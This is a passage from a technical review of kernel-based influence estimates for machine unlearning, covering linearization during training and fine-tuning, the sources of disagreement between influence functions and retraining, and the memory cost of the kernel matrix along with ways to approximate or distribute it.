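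The acceptable gap depends on the size of the effect being estimated. A difference of 0.02 between the two models' outputs hardly affects accuracy, but removing a single example may change a prediction by only 0.001. The estimate can still be good, because much of the gap is present both with and without the example and cancels in the difference. One cannot tell from the table how much cancels, but one can find out by retraining the network for a handful of removed sets, from the same starting parameters and with the same order of examples, and comparing the actual changes with the estimates.

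## Do real networks, including fine-tuned language models, stay close to their linearization?

Networks trained from scratch in the usual way generally do not stay close to their linearization. Their kernel changes quickly at the start of training, and a linearization around the initial parameters makes far more errors than the network. A pre-trained model can stay much closer to linear during fine-tuning, depending on how the developer sets up the task. Sun and Valaee suggest that dual influence may work for fine-tuned models, but they do not test this.

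### Training from scratch

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical kernel during ordinary training. Their main experiments used ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices at two times $s$ and $t$ as

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_sK_t^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_sK_s^\top)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_tK_t^\top)}} .$$

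The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slow, roughly constant rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so scheduled learning-rate cuts do not explain the slowdown. The measure may understate the change that matters for influence, because it is zero whenever one matrix is a multiple of the other, while dual influence depends on scale. Doubling $K$ has the same effect on the outputs as halving $\lambda$.

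Fort and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when linearized by training it normally up to some epoch, linearizing it there, and training only the linearization from then on. Linearizing after three or four epochs, instead of at the initial parameters, cut the error to a third or less. Linearizing after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs essentially matched full training.

The usual learning rates explain only part of the gap. When Fort and colleagues switched to a very low learning rate in the first few epochs, nonlinear training still beat the linearization. The advantage disappeared if they switched later.

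A kernel computed at the initial parameters therefore describes a much worse model than the one a developer would deploy. Linearizing later in training gives an accurate model but creates a problem for unlearning. The parameters at the new reference point already reflect the examples that the developer may later want to remove. Dual influence treats that reference point as fixed, so it can undo only the effects those examples had after the linearization.

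The early phase also makes retraining unpredictable. Fort and colleagues copied partly trained networks and continued training each copy with different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended in separate regions of low loss, with high error on the straight line between them, while later copies ended in the same region. Deleting a training example changes the batches too. A retrained network may therefore end in a different region for reasons mostly unrelated to the example's content, and an estimate based on one trained network cannot predict this.

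### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Fine-tuning avoids the problem with the reference point because it starts from the pre-trained parameters, which depend on the fine-tuning examples only if the pre-training data also contained them. There is also reason to expect nearly linear training, because the criterion for lazy training in the previous section is proportional to the initial error, and a pre-trained model's error on the new task may already be small.

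In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) studied whether language models stay close to their linearization during fine-tuning. They used 14 language tasks and masked language models, which learn by predicting hidden words. They say training shows kernel behaviour if each step changes the outputs by about as much as a first-order approximation predicts, and if the output gradients stay about the same as before fine-tuning.

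Malladi and colleagues found that kernel regression with the pre-trained model's gradients performed well only with a meaningful prompt. To classify a film review with a prompt, the developer adds a phrase such as "It was ..." to the review and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. In standard fine-tuning, the developer instead puts a new classifier on top of the network and trains both. When kernel regression performed well, the kernel could often describe the course of fine-tuning too.

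They argue that a prompt turns the task into one the model has already been trained on. They call a task natural if the slope of the loss at the pre-trained outputs goes to zero as the network gets wider, and they prove that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task can show kernel behaviour. A randomly initialized classifier does not meet this condition, because its initial errors remain large at any width. In the experiments, however, they first fitted the new classifier with the rest of the network frozen, which should remove much of this error. The kernel still performed poorly without a prompt, so a small initial error may not be enough for kernel behaviour.

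This evidence for dual influence is encouraging but indirect, because two models can have the same accuracy and still respond differently when an example is removed. The accuracies also match only approximately. Malladi and colleagues cite earlier image recognition work by Wei and colleagues, in which kernel regression came within six percentage points of fine-tuning. Removing a few examples usually changes accuracy by much less than six points.

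#### Adam and low-rank updates

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly like an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel,

$$k_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla f(x,\theta_0),\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla f(x',\theta_0)\big\rangle ,$$

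which is not symmetric in $x$ and $x'$. They also cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

If the loss penalizes distance from $\theta_0$ and training converges, a linearized model reaches the same parameters with any optimizer, because there is only one minimizer. Fine-tuning often has no such penalty and stops after a few epochs. The parameter change is then a sum of sign vectors, which need not be a combination of the rows of $J$, so the equation $\theta^*=\theta_0+J^\top\alpha^*$ can fail.

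Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, replaces the update of a weight matrix $W$ with a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. In the common set-up, $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero. Malladi and colleagues use the kernel view to explain why such methods perform about as well as full fine-tuning, and a short calculation shows the idea. If $G$ is the gradient of an output with respect to $W$, the initial gradient with respect to $B$ is $GA^\top$, and the one with respect to $A$ is zero. For two inputs with gradients $G$ and $G'$, the layer adds to the kernel

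$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(GA^\top A\,G'^\top\big).$$

If the entries of $A$ are scaled so that $A^\top A$ equals the identity on average, the expected value is $\operatorname{Tr}(GG'^\top)$, the layer's contribution in full fine-tuning. The low-rank kernel is therefore a noisy estimate of the full one, but only at the start of training. Once $B$ is nonzero, $A$ also receives a gradient, and the product $BA$ is nonlinear in the trainable parameters even if the model is linear in $W$.

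### A symmetry test on a larger language model

*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) measures influence directly, by fine-tuning a model on one example and recording how the loss on each other example changes. If the model is close to linear, the effect of example $a$ on example $b$ should roughly equal the effect of $b$ on $a$. To first order, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $a$ changes the loss on $b$ by $-\eta\,\nabla L_a\cdot\nabla L_b$, which is the same if the two examples are swapped.

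They first trained a small convolutional network on images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on single handwritten digits. The influences were roughly symmetric. They repeated the test on Phi-3, a language model with 3.82 billion parameters, using invented facts that the model could not have seen. They report that influence was generally asymmetric in this test, but in the same part of the paper they also describe the influence of training as symmetric, unlike that of prompting.

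Neither result is much evidence about linearity over a whole training run. Any differentiable model passes the test if the step is small enough, even one whose kernel later changes completely. A perfectly linear model can also fail it when the steps are large. Suppose two predictions are each too low by 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the kernel values are $K_{aa}=1$, $K_{bb}=4$ and $K_{ab}=1$. Training on $a$ until it fits raises the output for $b$ by 1 and lowers the loss on $b$ by 0.5. Training on $b$ until it fits raises the output for $a$ by only 0.25 and lowers the loss on $a$ by 0.22. Adam may also cause asymmetry, as the sign kernel shows.

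### Kernel-based influence on finite networks

Zhang and Zhang provide the most direct test, since they compare kernel estimates with retraining. Their correlations were 0.97 or higher at every width (see the previous section), but the conditions were unusually favourable to linear behaviour. They used very wide layers, penalized the weights' distance from their initial values, trained only the weights into the hidden layer, kept the initial outputs close to zero and ran 5,000 full-batch epochs. With 5,000 training images from two classes, even the narrowest MNIST network had more than 1,500 trainable parameters per training output.

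They also explain when the first-order estimate goes wrong. If $\kappa_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, its relative error is at least

$$\frac{\kappa_{\min}}{\kappa_{\min}+\lambda},$$

apart from a correction that is usually small. This agrees with the leave-one-out formula, in which the first-order estimate of the change in output falls short by a fraction equal to the leverage, and no example can have a leverage below this ratio. Experiments with $\lambda$ between 1/16 and 16 followed the bound well.

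The error was larger for training images in sparse regions of the data, where few similar images constrain the prediction. People often use influence functions to find these unusual examples. The Newton step in the dual system avoids this weakness.

Zhang and Zhang also used the kernel to track how influence changes during training. They gave 40% of the images wrong labels and found the most influential training images for each test image at different times. Correctly labelled images dominated at first, then mislabelled ones did as the model began to fit them. The mislabelled share fell again after the model had learned them, so an influence score depends on when training stops.

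#### Unlearning and explanation with the same kernel

Removing data through a linearized network is an older idea than dual influence. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) derive a correction to the trained parameters from the differential equations that describe how a linearized network trains. They add random noise, shaped to the geometry of the loss, to destroy information that the correction leaves behind. They also bound how much an outsider could learn about the removed data from each query to the network. Sun and Valaee apply a correction without noise, so on a nonlinear network any error in their estimate may leave traces of the removed data in the parameters.

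*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the neural tangent kernel to build surrogate models that explain a trained network. Even if such a surrogate reproduces the network's predictions, its influence estimates can still be wrong, because it may not reproduce how those predictions would change if training data were removed.

### Why parameter-space influence also misses retraining

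Nonlinearity is only one reason why influence estimates disagree with retraining. Basu and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that the estimates are often fragile and erroneous in deep networks. In reply, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement for a single removed example into five parts:

- The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from the initial parameters and continuing from the trained ones. The two can end at different minima.
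- The **proximity gap** comes from damping, a constant that users add to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters.
- The **non-convergence gap** appears when training stopped early. Continuing without the example then also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the removal.
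- The **linearization error** comes from the first-order approximation of the problem that remains.
- The **solver error** comes from solving the linear system only approximately.

They trained each model, removed 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. The table gives some of their results. The rows can't be compared because the outputs differ in number and scale.

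| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

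The small linearization errors are consistent with the large kernel changes that Fort and colleagues found, because Bae and colleagues linearized around the trained parameters, removed only one example and used damping to keep the parameters close. A network can be almost linear over such a short distance even if it is far from linear over its whole training path. This supports computing the kernel at the trained parameters, at least for small removals. The transformer, the closest of these models to a modern language model, had the largest linearization error, but it was only about 3% of the sum of the five parts.

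When Bae and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of a fully connected network's training data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. Wider layers reduced the linearization error, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts of the error. Sun and Valaee removed similar shares in their main unlearning tests, but their networks were linearized and so had no warm-start gap. The Newton step is exact for the network they trained with squared error. For the one they trained with cross-entropy, an error remains because the curvature of the loss changes.

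### What the estimates measure instead

The first three parts are not computational errors. They arise because influence functions and retraining answer different questions. Bae and colleagues therefore define the quantity that influence functions do approximate and call it the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. For the error on example $i$, the Bregman divergence is

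$$D_i(f,f_s)=\ell(f,y_i)-\ell(f_s,y_i)-\nabla\ell(f_s,y_i)^\top(f-f_s).$$

It measures how far the error rises above its tangent at the old output $f_s$, so for a convex error it is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. With half the squared error, it is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The response to removing example $j$ is the minimizer of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),f(x_i,\theta_s)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell\big(f(x_j,\theta),y_j\big)+\frac\mu2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 ,$$

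where $\mu$ is the damping strength. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to the old ones, the second pushes up the error on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$. Without the second term, $\theta_s$ is already optimal, even if training stopped long before convergence.

This definition also gives a reason to leave out the model's curvature, as dual influence does. The curvature term in the Hessian is proportional to the slope of the error, and the divergence has zero slope at the old outputs, so only the Gauss-Newton term and the damping remain. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the Gauss-Newton version as the exact influence on a different object, rather than an approximation. It is exact only for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, so removing the example completely still involves a linearization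 error.

The estimates matched this new target much better than they matched retraining. For a fully connected network on a tenth of MNIST, the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with continued training and 0.98 with the new target. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. A few extreme points probably produced the −0.55, since there were only twenty removals and the corresponding rank correlation was 0.01. Agreement with the new target was not equally strong for every network, and the rank correlation for LeNet, a small convolutional network, was only 0.52.

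With early stopping, these questions have different answers even in the simplest model. Suppose we fit the single number $\theta$ from the first section to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The minimizer is 4, but gradient descent starts at 0 and stops at 3. The effect of removing the 10 then depends on what we compare.

| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| Continue from 3 to convergence without the 10 | −1 |
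| Retrain from 0 without the 10 and stop at the same time | −1.5 |
| Train to convergence with and without the 10 | −2 |
| Proximal Bregman response, without damping | −2.33 |

#### Is this a good enough target?

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses do not need exact retraining, so their target can be useful even if they chose it to fit the estimator. When they gave random labels to 10% of the training images, both the estimates and the new target helped to find the mislabelled ones. They also compared the estimates with a target closer to ordinary retraining, the difference between continuing training with the example and continuing without it. On MNIST, this difference had a correlation of 0.73 with estimates that used the full Hessian, compared with 0.21 when they only continued training without the example. Much of the disagreement with continued training therefore came from the extra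 training rather than from removing the example.

Later work has adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to justify a damped Gauss-Newton matrix for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the new target as a way to drop the original's unrealistic assumptions.

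The defence works for explanation but is much weaker for unlearning. A developer who must delete data wants a model that never learned from it, but the proximal Bregman response is designed to stay close to the predictions of a model trained on that data.

### Which gaps dual influence shares

For a linearized model with a positive penalty, the warm-start gap is zero because the objective has only one minimizer. The gap returns when a network leaves the linear regime, and the kernel form does not reduce it.

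The proximity gap is also zero if the $\lambda$ in the dual system is the penalty that the developer used in training. Bae and colleagues, like many developers, trained their fully connected networks without a penalty. Applying dual influence to such a network means choosing a positive $\lambda$ after training, which is the same as damping.

The linearization error depends on where one computes the kernel. The error is comparable to what Bae and colleagues measured if one uses the trained parameters, but it also includes the kernel's drift over all of training if one uses $\theta_0$. Conjugate gradient can run until the solver error is negligible.

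Dual influence shares the non-convergence gap, since the formula $\alpha^*=-u/\lambda$ assumes that the gradient is zero. However, the dual system can estimate the proximal Bregman response without this assumption. Multiply the objective above by $n$, write $\lambda$ for $n\mu$, and linearize the network around $\theta_s$. For a removed group $F$, the divergences of the removed examples cancel against their losses, leaving only a term that is linear in their outputs. The Newton step is then $J^\top\Delta\alpha$, with

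$$\Delta\alpha_F=\frac{u_F}{\lambda},\qquad \big(\lambda I+SK_{RR}\big)\,\Delta\alpha_R=-\frac1\lambda\,S\,K_{RF}\,u_F ,$$

where $u_F$ holds the slopes of the removed examples' errors, and the Jacobian and kernel come from $\theta_s$. This is the dual system for a fixed penalty, with $-u_F/\lambda$ in place of $\alpha^*_F$. The extra term in $\alpha^*_R$, which Sun and Valaee need because they average the loss, has to go, since it does assume convergence.

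A developer who wants to know what retraining with the same stopping time would give needs a different formula. Zhang and Zhang use one for squared error without a penalty and with initial outputs of zero. For half the summed squared error, the linearized model trained on the retained examples for a time $\tau$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) predicts

$$f(x_t;\tau)=K(x_t,X_R)\,K_{RR}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\tau K_{RR}}\big)\,y_R .$$

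Subtracting the same expression for the full training set gives the effect of the removal at that moment. The calculation still uses only kernel values, but it requires an exponential of the kernel matrix instead of one linear solve. It is also only as accurate as the linearization.

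## How much memory does the kernel matrix need?

The kernel matrix has $nC$ rows and $nC$ columns, so its storage grows with the square of $nC$. Doubling either the training set or the number of outputs quadruples the storage. Sun and Valaee acknowledge the matrix as a limitation of their method and write that its size grows with the product of outputs and examples, which is true of the number of rows and columns but not of the storage.

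The table gives the storage calculated as $4(nC)^2$ bytes, with each entry stored as a 32-bit (four-byte) number. ImageNet is a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Training set | Examples $n$ | Outputs $C$ | Rows $nC$ | Kernel matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of MNIST | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 1.6 GB |
| Part of MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 40 GB |
| All of MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | 600,000 | 1.44 TB |
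| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 1.28 billion | 6.6 exabytes |

An exabyte is a million terabytes. Between the last two rows, the increase in images multiplies the storage by about 460, and the increase in outputs multiplies it by 10,000.

Because $K$ is symmetric, storing half of it is enough. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this for 5 million computer-generated images in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. With one row per image and 64-bit numbers, half the matrix still took about 100 terabytes. They chose 64 bits because the eigenvalues of neural kernels span several orders of magnitude, and lower precision can make the predictions worse. For dual influence, 32 bits may be enough if the penalty is strong. Rounding shifts the eigenvalues by at most roughly $10^{-7}$ of the largest one, which does little harm if $\lambda$ is much larger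 than that. A very weak penalty may require 64 bits, which would double every figure in the table.

### The faster method can need more memory

For Sun and Valaee's MNIST network and 2,000 images, the full Jacobian would take about 233 GB, the kernel matrix $K$ takes 1.6 GB, and a single parameter vector takes 12 MB. Conjugate gradient in parameter space stores only a few such vectors, so it uses much less memory than the dual form. However, Sun and Valaee found the dual solve faster on this network once $K$ was in memory. The kernel matrix saves time because it stores the results of network computations that the parameter-space solver repeats at every step.

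The dual form has fewer unknowns as long as $nC<p$, which for this network allows about 291,000 ten-class images. But $K$ is smaller than one parameter vector only if $(nC)^2<p$, which allows just 170 images. When $nC=p$, $K$ is as large as the 34-terabyte Hessian that the dual form is meant to avoid. For $K$ to be smaller than a parameter vector with 2,000 images and ten outputs, the model would need more than 400 million parameters.

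A large deletion request also reduces the memory needed. Removing 90% of the 2,000 images leaves a retained block $K_{RR}$ with 1% of the full matrix's entries, or 16 MB. The right-hand side of the dual system also needs the product $K_{RF}\alpha^*_F$, but one backward and one forward pass through the network can compute it without storing $K_{RF}$. A developer who expects many different requests would still store the whole matrix and extract the relevant block for each one, as Sun and Valaee do.

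### Building the matrix without the full Jacobian

The 233 GB Jacobian never has to be in memory all at once. The inner product of two gradients is a sum over layers, so one can compute $K$ layer by layer, adding each layer's contribution to the total and then discarding that layer's derivatives. One can also fill in $K$ block by block, working on small groups of images.

Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, go further by using the structure of each layer's derivatives. Take a fully connected layer with input $a$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of one network output with respect to the values that the layer computes. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is then the outer product $\delta a^\top$. For two outputs, the inner product of these gradients is

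$$\big\langle\delta a^\top,\;\delta' a'^\top\big\rangle=(\delta\cdot\delta')(a\cdot a').$$

In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, the two vectors hold 2,048 numbers, while the gradient they replace holds more than a million. For the whole MNIST network and all 2,000 images, the vectors take about 0.3 GB. Storing the vectors instead loses no information, but it shrinks only the Jacobian, and $K$ still needs 1.6 GB. In convolutional layers, the same weights act at many positions, so each gradient is a sum of outer products and the saving is smaller.

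### Why language models are the hard case

An image classifier has one output per class. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a text by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Its number of outputs per example is therefore the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 entries on 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each. Each text has 25 million outputs, and the whole training set has 25 billion. In 32-bit numbers, the kernel matrix would take 2,500 exabytes, about 380 times as much as for ImageNet. Even the block for a single token paired with itself has 50,000 rows and takes 10 GB, more than twice the 4 GB of a parameter vector.

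The dual form also loses the advantage of having fewer unknowns, because it has 25 billion, which is 25 times the number of parameters. Forty texts are enough to reach $nC=p$. Low-rank fine-tuning makes the comparison worse for the kernel, since it reduces the number of trainable parameters but not the number of outputs.

The memory the kernel matrix needs depends more on the task than on the model. In the prompt-based classification that Malladi and colleagues studied, only the scores for a few label words matter. With 1,000 film reviews and two label words, the kernel matrix has 2,000 rows and takes 16 MB, even if the model has billions of parameters.

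### Infinitely wide networks need one row per example

The second section mentioned that an $n$-by-$n$ matrix is enough for an infinitely wide network that ends in a fully connected layer. The kernel matrix of such a network has the form

$$K=\Sigma\otimes I_C ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the $n$-by-$n$ matrix and $I_C$ is the identity matrix for $C$ outputs. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which here replaces each entry of $\Sigma$ with that entry times $I_C$. For two examples and two outputs,

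$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\b&d\end{pmatrix}\otimes I_2=\begin{pmatrix}a&0&b&0\\0&a&0&b\\b&0&d&0\\0&b&0&d\end{pmatrix}.$$

Storing only $\Sigma$ cuts the memory by a factor of $C^2$. For 10,000 images and ten outputs, the size of Sun and Valaee's test of an infinitely wide MNIST network, this reduces it from 40 GB to 0.4 GB. Their two graphics cards have 24 GB in total, too little for the full matrix. To multiply $K$ by a vector without forming $K$, one arranges the vector as an $n$-by-$C$ table and multiplies the table by $\Sigma$.

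With squared error, the dual system also splits into $C$ separate systems that share the matrix $\Sigma$. Cross-entropy prevents this split because softmax makes the curvature for one class depend on the scores of the others, but the storage still falls by the same factor.

Finite networks have this Kronecker structure only approximately. The last layer computes every class score from the same hidden values, using a separate row of weights for each class. At initialization these rows are random and independent, so the inner products between the gradients of different scores tend to cancel. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) prove that for fully connected ReLU networks, the kernel entries between different outputs shrink relative to the other entries as one over the square root of the width. Training removes the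 independence, and in their experiments the kernels of practical networks were far from diagonal. A developer who assumes the Kronecker form for such a network saves memory but solves the system with a kernel that differs from the network's own.

### One scalar per example

A model with a single output needs only one row per example in the kernel matrix. One output is enough for two classes, because the difference between their scores determines the prediction. Sun and Valaee's network for telling 3s from 8s has one output, so the kernel matrix for its 10,000 images takes 0.4 GB.

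With more classes, one could try to use each example's loss as its only output. The gradient of the loss is enough for the first-order optimality condition, but the error is then a linear function of the output, so the curvature is lost and $S$ is zero. With a fixed penalty, the dual system becomes $\lambda\,\Delta\alpha_R=0$, so the removal does not change the retained examples' dual variables. The estimated parameter change is the removed gradient divided by $\lambda$. This amounts to comparing gradients without the inverse Hessian, which was inaccurate for many images in Koh and Liang's test.

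The margin keeps some of the curvature. If $q$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, the margin is its log-odds, and cross-entropy is a convex function of it:

$$m=\log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \ell=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial m^2}=q(1-q).$$

Using $m$ as the output reproduces the gradient of each example exactly. To see what it loses, split the example's full Gauss-Newton curvature into two parts:

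$$q(1-q)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top+(1-q)\,V .$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of the wrong classes' scores, weighted by how probable the model considers each wrong class. Using the margin keeps the first part and drops the second. Even when the model is confident, the second part isn't negligible relative to the first, because $q(1-q)$ and $1-q$ are almost equal when $q$ is close to 1. The second part is small if one wrong class gets nearly all the remaining probability, or if the gradients of the wrong classes' scores are similar. Otherwise, the estimate overstates how freely the model can change.

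For the language model above, one margin per token gives 500,000 rows and a 1 TB matrix. One margin per text would need only 4 MB, but the probability of a whole text is too small for the estimate to work well. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, a 500-token text has a probability of $10^{-500}$. The curvature $q(1-q)$ is then effectively zero, and the estimate again reduces to a comparison of gradients.

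Scalars based on the loss or the margin also require a correct label for every test input whose loss or margin is being predicted. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* avoids loss-based kernels because its goal is to explain predictions on unlabelled data.

### Summing the class scores

Mohamadi and colleagues replace each $C$-by-$C$ block of the kernel matrix with a single number. They add up all the class scores, divide by $\sqrt C$, and take inner products of the gradients of the result:

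$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1C\,\Big\langle\nabla\sum_{c=1}^{C} f_c(x),\;\nabla\sum_{c=1}^{C} f_c(x')\Big\rangle .$$

The approximate kernel matrix is then $\hat K\otimes I_C$. With 64-bit entries, the storage needed for the kernel matrix of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images falls from more than 1.8 TB to about 18 GB.

This works at initialization because a sum of independent random weight rows, divided by $\sqrt C$, has the same distribution as any one of them. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the relative error at initialization shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Their proof does not cover trained networks, although there are good reasons, discussed in the previous section, to compute the kernel at the trained parameters.

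The approximation can be inaccurate because the formula adds up all the entries of the block, including those between different outputs, and divides by $C$. Suppose that in a ten-class model the off-diagonal entries average 5% of the diagonal ones. There are nine of them for each diagonal entry, so $\hat k$ is 45% too large. If their signs vary, they partly cancel and the error is smaller.

Cross-entropy loss doesn't change when the same number is added to all of an example's scores, so the gradients for the output weights always sum to zero across the classes. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the sum of the weight rows therefore keeps its random starting value. Even after training, the part of $\hat k$ that comes from the hidden layers depends on this random sum instead of the weights that separate the classes.

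Mohamadi and colleagues tested the approximation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with four types of network trained for 200 epochs. The difference between the summed kernel and the full one grew during training, but the predictions of kernel regression with the two kernels converged and were almost identical after 50 epochs. They call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that both regressions start from the trained network's outputs and correct only its remaining errors. If those errors are small, any two kernels will give similar predictions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the two kernels would also give similar influence estimates.

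The test on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it wants labelled next, is closer to the problem of influence. The method uses the kernel to predict how much training on a new example would change the model's outputs. When the model started with 100 labelled MNIST images and added 20 at a time, the summed kernel led to the same accuracy as the full one in about 15% of the time. However, choosing useful examples requires only a rough ranking, and adding an example is not quite the same as removing one.

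Some earlier work used the gradient of just one class score, which saves as much memory. Novak and colleagues warn that such shortcuts lower the quality of the kernel as a predictor of how a network trains and generalizes. The trace kernel in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* instead adds up only the diagonal entries of each block. Dividing that sum by $C$ gives the multiple of the identity closest to the block in squared error. The trace kernel needs the gradient of every output, so it takes longer to compute than the summed kernel. Its main version also rescales each value to a cosine similarity, which discards the scale of $K$ and makes it unsuitable for dual influence.

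### Random projection and low-rank approximations

Another way to save memory is to compress the gradients. Let $\Omega$ be a random matrix with $d$ rows and $p$ columns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each gradient shrinks from $p$ numbers to $d$:

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,J\,\Omega^\top,\qquad K\approx\Phi\Phi^\top .$$

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* uses $d=10{,}240$ and takes the idea from TRAK, an attribution method for large models. The storage of $\Phi$ grows with $nC$ instead of its square, so for all of MNIST with ten outputs, $\Phi$ would take about 25 GB, compared with 1.44 TB for $K$. The push-through identity then reduces the problem to a system with only $d$ unknowns, whose matrix takes about 0.4 GB. The random matrix for the MNIST network would take about 119 GB, so the software should generate it in pieces from a fixed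 seed.

The projected inner products contain random errors of about $1/\sqrt d$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is 1% for $d = 10{,}000$. An error of this size is harmless for similar examples but can exceed the true inner product for nearly unrelated ones. The projection also turns the model into one with $d$ parameters, whose leverages sum to at most $d$. With 600,000 training outputs, the average leverage therefore cannot exceed 0.017. If the real network has higher leverage than this, the projected version will underestimate the effect of removing an example.

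Low-rank methods choose $r$ rows of the kernel matrix as representatives. The Nyström approximation rebuilds the rest from them,

$$K\approx K_{:Z}\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,K_{Z:},$$

where $Z$ is the chosen set. The storage is $nC\,r$ numbers. Adlam and colleagues compared this and three other approximations with the full kernel on 1.6 million images. Accuracy improved as they raised the rank to 50,000, but even the best approximation remained clearly worse than the full kernel. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, reached a similar conclusion for simpler kernels. On nearly all their datasets the exact method beat the approximations, often with less than half the prediction error.

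These comparisons concern prediction, and influence is probably more sensitive. The two-example model from the second section, with $K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and $\lambda=1$, shows why. If the first example is the only representative, the approximation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second example's kernel value with itself falls from 2 to 0.5, and its leverage falls from 0.625 to 0.143, because the approximation keeps only what this example shares with the first one. An unusual training example shares little with any representative, so its estimated influence can fall almost to zero.

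### Splitting the matrix across devices

Splitting $K$ across devices loses no accuracy because its entries don't change. Sun and Valaee's code can divide it between two graphics cards, each of which multiplies its own part by the current vector. This reduces the memory needed per device, but the total stays the same. The 1.44 TB matrix for all of MNIST would need at least 18 devices with 80 GB each, and the ImageNet matrix would need about 80 million.

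Adlam and colleagues divided their kernel matrix for 5 million images into about 500,000 blocks of 5,000 by 5,000 entries. Different machines computed the blocks independently and wrote them to disk. During the solve, one machine ran conjugate gradient and sent pieces of the current vector to the others. Because the matrix was split by columns as well as rows, each machine needed only part of the vector, which greatly reduced communication time.

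Disk storage costs less than memory, but conjugate gradient has to read the matrix from disk at every step. At 5 GB per second, one pass over 1.44 TB takes almost five minutes. Sun and Valaee's version of the dual system multiplies by $K_{RR}$ twice per step, while the simpler version from the second section does so only once.

### Never storing the matrix

Conjugate gradient needs only the product of $K$ with a vector. Wang and colleagues compute a few rows of the kernel matrix, multiply them by the vector, and discard them before computing the next. Memory then grows in proportion to $n$, but the whole matrix has to be computed again at every step. With eight graphics cards, they trained models on more than a million data points.

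That is acceptable for the kernels they used, where a short formula gives each entry. Adlam and colleagues considered it infeasible for neural kernels. For CIFAR-10, a simple kernel takes less than a minute to compute on one graphics processor, but one convolutional architecture's kernel takes around 300 hours.

For a finite network, automatic differentiation offers a shorter route. Since $K=JJ^\top$,

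$$Kv=J\,(J^\top v).$$

A backward pass computes $J^\top v$, a vector of length $p$, and a forward pass then applies $J$ to it, giving $JJ^\top v$. Novak and colleagues use this product to compute $K$, but a solver can also use it directly without building the matrix. This makes the computation possible in principle even for the language model with 25 billion outputs, because the solver can process the texts in small batches.

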